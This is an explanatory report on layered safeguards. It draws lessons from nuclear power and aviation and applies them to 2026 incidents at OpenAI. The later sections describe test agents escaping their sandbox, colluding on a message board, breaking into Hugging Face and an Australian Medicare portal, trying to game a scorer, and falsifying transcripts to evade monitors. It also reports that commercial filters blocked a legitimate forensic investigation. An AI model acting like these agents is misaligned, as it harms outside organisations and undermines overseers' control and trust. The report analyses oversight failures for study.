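The three sub-systems don't have equal powers. If the industry neglects safety, the regulator can stop its operations. If both fall short, stakeholders can apply political pressure, but the report states that their involvement doesn't replace the regulator's oversight. They mainly contribute by making the other two explain themselves in public, which is meant to keep them alert. This matches the ratings for AI, where civil society was a weak substitute for an institution but still hard to do without.

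Each sub-system should also have layers of its own. The industry's layers are the operator's internal checks, the other companies in the country, reviews by nuclear companies abroad, and reviews by bodies such as the IAEA. The report acknowledges that people may see such reviews as part of the industry or of the regulator's work, and so not truly independent. Reviewers may also keep some findings private so that everyone can speak frankly, which makes it harder for the public to follow up.

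A harder problem is that the scheme depends on the government, which writes the laws for all three sub-systems and is responsible for the whole system. The Japanese government had shared the mistaken assumption. The report recommends parliamentary scrutiny and international review, though it acknowledges that an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and foreign reviewers had not been enough in 2011. Its recommendations are sensible, but no one has been able to test whether they make institutions fail together less often.

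Japan also changed its engineering rules. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, began work in September 2012, and its requirements came into force the next year. They require each level of defence to achieve its aim without relying on the others. An operator can't justify a low sea wall by pointing to excellent emergency pumps, and must plan for a meltdown assuming that the earlier levels have already failed.

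This rule is stricter than multiplying failure rates, which lets a strong level offset a weak one. It is also more expensive, and some of the money may go into a level that hardly needed it. But misjudging one level does less damage, because no other level has been relaxed on the basis of that judgment. The rule doesn't by itself make the levels independent. Two adequate levels can still fail in the same flood, so the new requirements also include measures against common causes and a new assessment of earthquakes and tsunamis.

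### The accidents that didn't happen

In all three accidents, compensation failed at least partly. Cases in which it succeeds seldom become famous. Suppose a safeguard fails 1,000 times and its backup catches 998 of the failures. A history of accidents will contain only the other two, so a reader who knew only that history would think the backup useless.

In March 2001, salty sea fog cut both outside power lines to a reactor at the Maanshan plant in Taiwan. According to Okamoto, damage to the electrical equipment kept one emergency generator from supplying power, and the second couldn't supply any either. The reactor had already been out of operation for about a day. No meltdown followed, and the incident is little known outside the industry.

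Engineers call such an event an accident precursor. The IAEA's 1996 report defines it as a failure or error that could have caused an accident if the plant had been in a different state or if one more thing had gone wrong. The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning about it when their accident happened 18 months later.

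Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to find precursors to core damage in the reports that plants have to file. For each event, analysts enter the equipment that failed into a mathematical model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

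Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two generators doesn't start. The other does, and the lights stay on. If that generator fails one time in 20, and the staff could restore power in time in nine cases out of ten, the chance of core damage was

1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200

The precursor programme counts that night, which a list of accidents would leave out, as one two-hundredth of a meltdown, because 200 such nights would lead to one on average. Adding up these fractions over many plants and years gives a rough estimate of how often the remaining layers will fail to make up for a lost one, without waiting for that to happen.

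The estimate corrects for the missing successes, but only as far as the model of the plant is right. Analysts still have to supply figures for common-cause failures, which are scarce, and they can't assess a danger that the model leaves out. In 1991, seawater leaked from a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi and flooded a room containing an emergency generator. The leak fits the definition of a precursor well, but TEPCO's risk studies did not consider flooding inside the plant, so a calculation based on them would have made it look almost harmless. The IAEA's technical volume concludes that a proper study of flooding would have shown that the generators, batteries and electrical panels all needed protection from water.

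## What does aviation show about backup between layers?

Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so investigators have many more failures to learn from than in nuclear power, where each major accident was nearly unique. They can also study failures that a backup caught. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths, so averages over several years are a better guide than a single year. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

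Aviation's layers are aircraft systems, pilots, air traffic controllers and regulators. They usually back each other up well, but in three well-known cases they didn't.

### The rule for catastrophic failures

The maker of a new airliner must show a regulator that the design is safe. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way to do this. A failure is "catastrophic" if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single failure may have this result, and every catastrophic outcome must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. In numbers, that is at most about once in a billion flight hours.

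The ban on single failures applies however reliable a part is, so a maker can't escape it by calculating that a valve would break only once in ten billion hours. The FAA allows a few exceptions, such as failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but it doesn't accept probability calculations as the argument for them.

The FAA also treats several failures as one if the maker can't show that they are independent. Two flight computers that each fail once in 32,000 hours just meet the one-in-a-billion standard if they fail independently. If one failure in a hundred disables both, about the share for pairs of pumps in nuclear plants, they fail together roughly 300 times as often as the standard allows.

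The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and concluded that a new design should have fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA treats the number as a guideline and says a calculation alone is generally not enough to prove that a failure is extremely improbable.

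An aircraft maker may count pilots as a backup in its safety case only if they have the information and time they need and the task doesn't require exceptional skill or strength. The FAA warns that pilots shouldn't replace sound design, and doesn't consider it currently feasible to quantify their errors. One of the most important backups on an aircraft is therefore assessed by judgement.

### Flying with something broken

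Airliners often take off with a piece of equipment out of order. The general US rule, eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, forbids this, with some exceptions, unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list. According to the FAA, US airlines adopted these lists in 1953, after regulators decided that an aircraft could be just as safe with some items not working. The lists are meant to let an aircraft fly for a minimum period until somebody can repair it.

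An airline's minimum equipment list sets out when an aircraft may fly with broken equipment and what must make up for it. Airlines base these lists on the manufacturer's master list. Under the standard of EASA (2014), the European Union's aviation regulator, the master list gives the number of each item installed, the number that must work, and the repair deadline category. It also marks items for which the crew must follow a special procedure. Sofema Aviation Services (2017), a training company, gives the usual deadlines as three days for category B, ten for C and 120 for D, not counting the day the fault is found. Each category A item has its own deadline.

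Some aircraft have two air-conditioning units that also keep the cabin under pressure. In an invented but typical example, an entry in the aircraft's minimum equipment list might let it fly for ten days with one unit broken if the pilots stay at a lower altitude. Flying lower shortens the descent to breathable air if the other unit fails too, but it doesn't replace the broken unit. It also burns more fuel, which gives the airline a reason to make the repair soon.

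A fault with a 120-day deadline can last 40 times as long as one with a three-day deadline, so it would have to add a fortieth as much risk per day for the two to add the same total risk. In practice the FAA tells manufacturers to use engineering and operational judgement as well as their safety analyses, and to propose time limits where a broken item affects the chance of a serious failure.

Faults that are permitted individually can be dangerous together, especially if one broken item is the substitute for another. EASA therefore requires the minimum equipment list to address multiple broken items. The repair deadline also keeps a temporary substitute from becoming permanent, as do the nuclear limits on how long a plant may run with a safety system out of service.

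### Two working layers with opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had shut down part of the system that should have warned him. It had also shut down the main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

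The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-warning systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other by radio, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed the warning system but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about half a minute later. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

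Either layer alone would probably have prevented the collision. With only the controller's instruction, the Russian plane would have passed below the cargo plane, which would have stayed level. With only the warning systems, the Russian plane would have climbed while the cargo plane descended. The layers were independent, which protects against shared failures but also meant that the controller didn't know the warning systems' instructions to the pilots. If two independent layers each choose at random between two equally good manoeuvres, their choices will differ half the time.

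Safeguards that can only block an action don't have this problem. If either of two chatbot filters blocks a request, the other can't undo the refusal. Layers can conflict when they control what a system does, as when one program restarts a failing system while another tries to shut it down. Such layers need a rule for which one takes priority.

In 2002, aviation had no clear rule for what pilots should do when a controller and the warning system disagreed. The international guidance and the airlines' manuals were inconsistent, and the Russian crew's documents gave considerable weight to the controller. The danger was already known, because in January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite its warning system's instruction to climb. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation body,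 clarified that pilots must follow the warning system even against a controller's instruction, because the system has more recent information at close range and coordinates both aircraft. Under this rule, a controller can no longer correct the warning system when it is wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

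The single-failure rule allowed this because Boeing had not classified an unwanted activation as catastrophic. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A US congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement. When the sensor failed, several alarms also went off, which made the cause harder to recognise.

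The regulator, the FAA, was meant to catch such mistakes. But American law lets it delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing's staff did much of that work for the MAX. FAA engineers lacked complete information about MCAS after Boeing made it more powerful during development. The sensor design, the pilots' role as backup and the FAA's approval all depended on the same assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

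| Date | Event | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, and 189 people die | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to give pilots instructions for an unwanted nose-down movement | 9 |
| Early December 2018 | The FAA estimates that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrects it | About 35 |
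| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, and 157 people die | 132 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft | 133 |
| 12 March 2019 | The European Union grounds it | 134 |
| 13 March 2019 | The United States grounds it | 135 |

For four months, the FAA relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate of 15 crashes covered the fleet's whole life, but the FAA was considering only the months until the software was ready. If the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft and each flew for 30 years, the roughly 350 in service at the time would do about 0.12% of that flying in six months, which implies about 0.02 crashes. A regulator might accept that risk for a short time. But the aircraft had already crashed once in its first 18 months of service, when there were even fewer of them, which suggests that the estimate was much too low.

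The Ethiopian crew began the procedure in the instructions and switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, but they were flying too fast to move the controls enough by hand. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better information had improved the pilots' chances, but it hadn't made them a reliable substitute for a second sensor.

Regulators outside the United States were the layer that finally compensated. They normally accept the FAA's judgement of an American aircraft, and they knew less about the MAX than the FAA did, but they could close their airspace to it without establishing the cause of the crashes. The FAA waited for evidence that linked the two accidents and found it in satellite tracking data and wreckage. The foreign groundings began the day after the second crash, too late to save the 346 people killed in the two accidents. They still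 took most of the fleet out of service and put pressure on the FAA. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and the revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors.

Congress changed the certification law in 2020. As Congress instructed, the FAA now puts more emphasis on aircraft manufacturers documenting how their systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. This makes assumptions about pilots harder to hide, but it may still be just as difficult to tell whether they are right.

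### The collision in Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided in the dark near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US air accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how every layer failed.

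Route design should have kept the aircraft apart. The FAA had put a helicopter route along the river, across the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and closer if it flew further from the bank. The route had no defined side boundaries. The NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had carried out the annual reviews its own rules required. The collision happened at about 278 feet, above the route's limit, and the Army hadn't made sure that its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

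The next layer was the controller, who was handling both helicopters and airliners that evening. He told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several sets of lights in the sky. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind it, but they didn't hear those words because one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds as he said them. The controller never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

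The controller was relying on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he hadn't positively identified it. The crew had missed the information that the jet was heading for a different runway, so they didn't expect it to cross their path.

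The last layer was the warning system in the jet. The jet's pilots had learned to obey the system's instructions even against a controller's, as the rule adopted after Überlingen requires. But the system suppresses instructions below 900 feet during descent, so they never received one. It only announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, and the pilots were trained not to manoeuvre on that alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The helicopter had no built-in warning system. Its pilots carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds ahead, but their helmets couldn't play the sound.

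The warning system's designers suppressed instructions near the ground because the technology of the time produced many unnecessary ones, including when pilots were already keeping apart by sight. This reduced false alarms but removed the backup for visual separation where aircraft fly closest together. The route and the controller also depended on visual separation, so safety depended on one pilot finding the right lights at night. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

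### The warnings that existed

Aviation has an unusually good system for reporting mistakes that did no harm. Airlines and the FAA run voluntary programmes in which pilots and controllers can report without punishment, and names are removed from the reports before analysts share them. NASA runs another programme, open to everyone in aviation. Pilots have less reason to fear reporting their own errors to NASA because it doesn't license them. Some other reports are compulsory, and radar also records events that people don't report.

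The table shows what the NTSB found about close encounters between helicopters and other aircraft near the Washington airport.

| Source | Encounters | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 | February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and an industry data programme |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 | March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and the data programme |
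| Voluntary reports to NASA | 33 | 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| Radar: less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA and the data programme |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

Many of the radar encounters were probably harmless, because the pilots may have seen each other. But in 85 of them, about 26 a year, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. If one such encounter in 1,000 led to a collision (an invented figure), there would be a collision about every 38 years. Analysts of nuclear accident precursors routinely make this kind of estimate. The FAA had the radar data but had not used them to track how close aircraft came to each other.

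The indicator that safety staff did watch was misleading. From 2020 to 2025, warning systems near the airport gave 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so Washington looked safer than average. But the systems gave no instructions below 900 feet, where the helicopter route crossed the approach, so the rate left out the encounters that might have revealed this gap in the warning layer. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport also didn't record the simpler "traffic" alerts.

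Some controllers at the airport did recognise the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the route. The FAA didn't adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. They also asked for warnings about dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. The controllers had the information and years to act on it, but no power to change the route.

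Others could change their own behaviour but lacked the information. The pilot of an aircraft without a warning system may never find out that it triggered an alert in another aircraft. The NTSB reports that one helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned that its flights had been setting off alerts. The Army didn't take part in the shared data programme, and the regional airline had no access to the radar analyses. Some FAA employees feared retaliation for raising safety problems, even though the formal reporting system was officially non-punitive.

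The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts in March 2025, less than two months after the collision and about 12 years after the near miss that first led controllers to ask for its removal.

### Did redundancy make flying safe?

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, doubts that calculated redundancy explains aviation's safety record. In his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that airliners are reliable mainly because their makers change designs slowly and learn from an enormous amount of flying.

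His argument starts from the fact that testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. If a system runs for a time T without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. This again assumes that the parts fail independently, which Butler and Finelli found no experiment could justify at such low rates. The calculation also leaves out any flaw that nobody has thought of.

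Yet airliners are extraordinarily reliable. Downer attributes this to manufacturers keeping most of a proven design and investigating what goes wrong, so each generation benefits from the lessons of the previous one. Early jets crashed far more often than modern ones, and many of the lessons came from those crashes. On this account, calculations come close to the truth because engineers base them on designs whose weaknesses earlier flights have already exposed.

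The FAA's guidance supports part of this, since it lets the maker of a simple, conventional system rely on engineering judgement and the service record of very similar systems instead of a full numerical analysis. The 737 MAX also fits Downer's account. The 737 family had been flying since the 1960s, but that experience couldn't reveal a fault in a function Boeing had just added.

Defenders of redundancy can reply that the most important rule, the ban on single failures, requires a backup even if nobody can calculate how reliable it is. Redundancy also lets engineers learn from failures more safely. When one of two engines fails, the pilots land and engineers examine the engine, whereas with no second engine the same failure could cause a crash. Downer makes a strong case against trusting calculated reliability figures, but it doesn't undermine the value of having a second engine.

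Experience isn't sufficient either, because it improves safety only when somebody studies it and has the authority to change things. In Washington, the route stayed where it was despite decades of flights and thousands of recorded encounters. IATA reports that governments completed only 63% of the investigation reports required for accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa.

AI developers are in a worse position than aircraft makers because they replace their models within months, and heavy use doesn't make up for the short time. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model each day, and a month passes without a catastrophe. After those three billion conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion ends in catastrophe. But at that volume, one in a billion would still mean a catastrophe every ten days. In general, after a time T without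 a catastrophe, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/T. If a model is replaced after six months, even a perfect record can show only that it would cause a catastrophe less than once every two months, however many people used it.

Some of this evidence can also apply to the next model if the two are similar enough. Aircraft makers who rely on an older system's record have to identify how the new system differs and explain why the record still applies. An AI developer would find this hard, because training can give a new model abilities that nobody specified and that its predecessor's users never encountered. Attackers also keep changing the kinds of attack a model has to withstand.

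A young technology can adopt the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, fixed limits on how long a system may run with a safeguard out of service, and protected reporting, because none of these requires a long record. Developers could also change their safeguards more slowly than their models. A sandbox or a system of access permissions that stays the same through several generations of models builds up its own track record, although its performance with weaker models is limited evidence of how well it will contain a stronger one.

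## What happened when the technical safeguards of AI companies failed?

Before 2026, there was little evidence about how AI safeguards fail in practice. That year, technical safeguards at several companies failed badly enough to affect outsiders, and accounts of the failures followed. Most of these accounts come from the companies whose safeguards failed, but they still show in some detail which layer failed, who noticed, who stopped the harm and how long each step took.

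In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A test with most safeguards off

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most its models could do, it left off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products. OpenAI (2026) also said it had deliberately not used the deployment safeguards it described in another post that same week. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that was never intended for release. The research model carried out most of the attack.

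The main protections left were the sandbox, security monitoring and whatever the models had learned in training about staying within a task. The sandbox was meant to isolate agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents got the software packages they needed from a shared service inside OpenAI that could reach the internet. A weakness in this service could end the isolation of every agent that used it, so the service was a coupling mechanism of the kind that causes common-cause failures.

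Unsolved tasks made trouble more likely. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and those stuck on a task began to leave messages for one another in the shared service. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among these 198.

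### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the July attack when the company's people or tools detected something wrong.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the shared service and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service.

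OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet and set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped with either failure. In May, the company had the information, but it didn't reach the people who later led the response, and they didn't know what the agents' messages meant. In June, the responders had the information, the power to stop the test and two weeks to spare, but they misjudged the danger.

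A nuclear plant operator who loses one generator must check the other for the same fault. OpenAI's July repair also fell short of this rule. The company fixed the faults that agents had used, but it restarted the tests with the same kind of service between the agents and the internet.

### Hugging Face finds the intruder

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran code on dozens of its servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into a public dataset.

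Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took five days at most. Its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

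Safeguards at other AI companies hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. These false alarms stopped legitimate users who were acting as the backup for another company's failed safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

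OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. That may be slightly generous, because many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't establish, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the 13th. Hugging Face removed the intruder, but we don't know how well it would have done against agents that kept running.

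It could also protect only its own systems. From 13 to 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

When Hugging Face published its statement, it knew an AI system had carried out the attack but not which model or whose. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

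Two days later, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal credentials. The agents had set it off by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials, but it had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

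Neither company could have connected the attack to the agents so quickly on its own. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation would not have gone off. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack, since the name of OpenAI's internal service appeared in its records, but it would still have needed OpenAI to stop the agents.

The two sides also understood the attack differently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by getting its solutions. Investigators who read the agents' reasoning concluded that many agents already had the answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The program made no such check,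 so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Hugging Face could use its own records to see what the agents did, but OpenAI held nearly all the evidence of why they did it.

### Seven hundred agents, two models

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

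Each agent's training should have acted as a safeguard, but in some cases it led the agent to express doubt without refusing. In written reasoning quoted by OpenAI, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another agent hesitated over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

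The 700 agents provided far fewer than 700 independent chances to refuse. They ran on only two models, both from the same company, so hundreds of agents probably shared any gap in one agent's training. They also read each other's messages, which spread both the idea of the attack and the means to carry it out.

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In its experiments, attacks on outside infrastructure during the test became more than 100 times rarer when it added the instructions and software that surround the model in its products. It also says its current monitoring, in which one AI model reads another's reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

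These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them retrospectively, on an incident it had already studied closely and used to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An unfamiliar kind of attack would be a harder test. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Falsified transcripts could mislead both a monitor that reads them and anyone who later relies on them to investigate.

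An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. The more important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule reverses the default in June, when the test kept running unless somebody made the case for stopping it. Like the deadlines for nuclear plants, the time limit is set before anyone is under pressure to keep going.

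In response to the attack, OpenAI's report calls for several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, an approach familiar to nuclear engineers. OpenAI assumes that models will attack these controls. Two separate barriers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider network, now have to fail before high-risk code can get out.

### An investigation on the company's terms

Unlike Hugging Face, METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning, but they could investigate only because OpenAI invited them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also limited the period they could examine. That period excluded the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. These would best show why the company's other safeguards didn't make up for the failure.

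The three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they pointed out gaps in the data after each visit and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They ended up with over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

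OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers in. They say this affected some judgement calls in the drafting but that they stand by their findings.

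According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. As a backup, the investigators had only the part of the information that OpenAI supplied, and no power to demand the rest or order changes. They also began work after the harm had occurred, so their work can only help with future incidents.

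### The pauses

OpenAI's strongest response was to stop using the systems involved. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Staff did not find one little-used version from the same model family until 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had learned of its role.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

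In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed them. It says the agents found no easy escape route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

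This is evidence both for and against the repaired safeguards. OpenAI stopped testing in September after a much smaller incident than the July takeover of its internal service. In July, it had restarted tests within two days. But the sandboxes still had serious holes two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and only a deliberate search revealed them. Monitoring appears to have worked better than the sandboxes, at least against agents that OpenAI had told to attack.

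Outsiders had little part in the decision to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

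A pause is a ban on deployment that the company imposes on itself. The company alone decided when each pause began, what it covered and what counted as safe enough to end it.

### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for similar incidents. One of the incidents it found had happened three weeks earlier. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

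The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal's own security failed too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The first website's defences stopped the same agent the same night, so a better-protected portal might have made up for the missing safeguards.

Nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The times given are Australian.

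- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, 54 days after it happened.
- On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI sent an email to an address where members of the public can report security problems.
- Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to hear of the breach.

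The public learned of it from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in late September, more than three months after the event.

The email came 83 days after the breach, which took 54 days to discover and another 29 to report. A law requiring companies to report a breach within a day of discovering it would have removed almost all of the 29-day delay, but the government would still have heard nothing until mid-August. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened the first 54 days. After the warning arrived, the government's own procedures caused further delay, which neither remedy would have prevented.

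OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, but took four weeks to send an email about Medicare. Hugging Face had already gone public and its staff suspected the connection, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, whereas Services Australia suspected nothing. Other possible reasons for the difference are that the Hugging Face attack was much more serious and that the Medicare one came to light in a review of billions of test and training runs. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He told parliament that it had since learned to inform people even when it knows only some of the facts.

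OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon appeared at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

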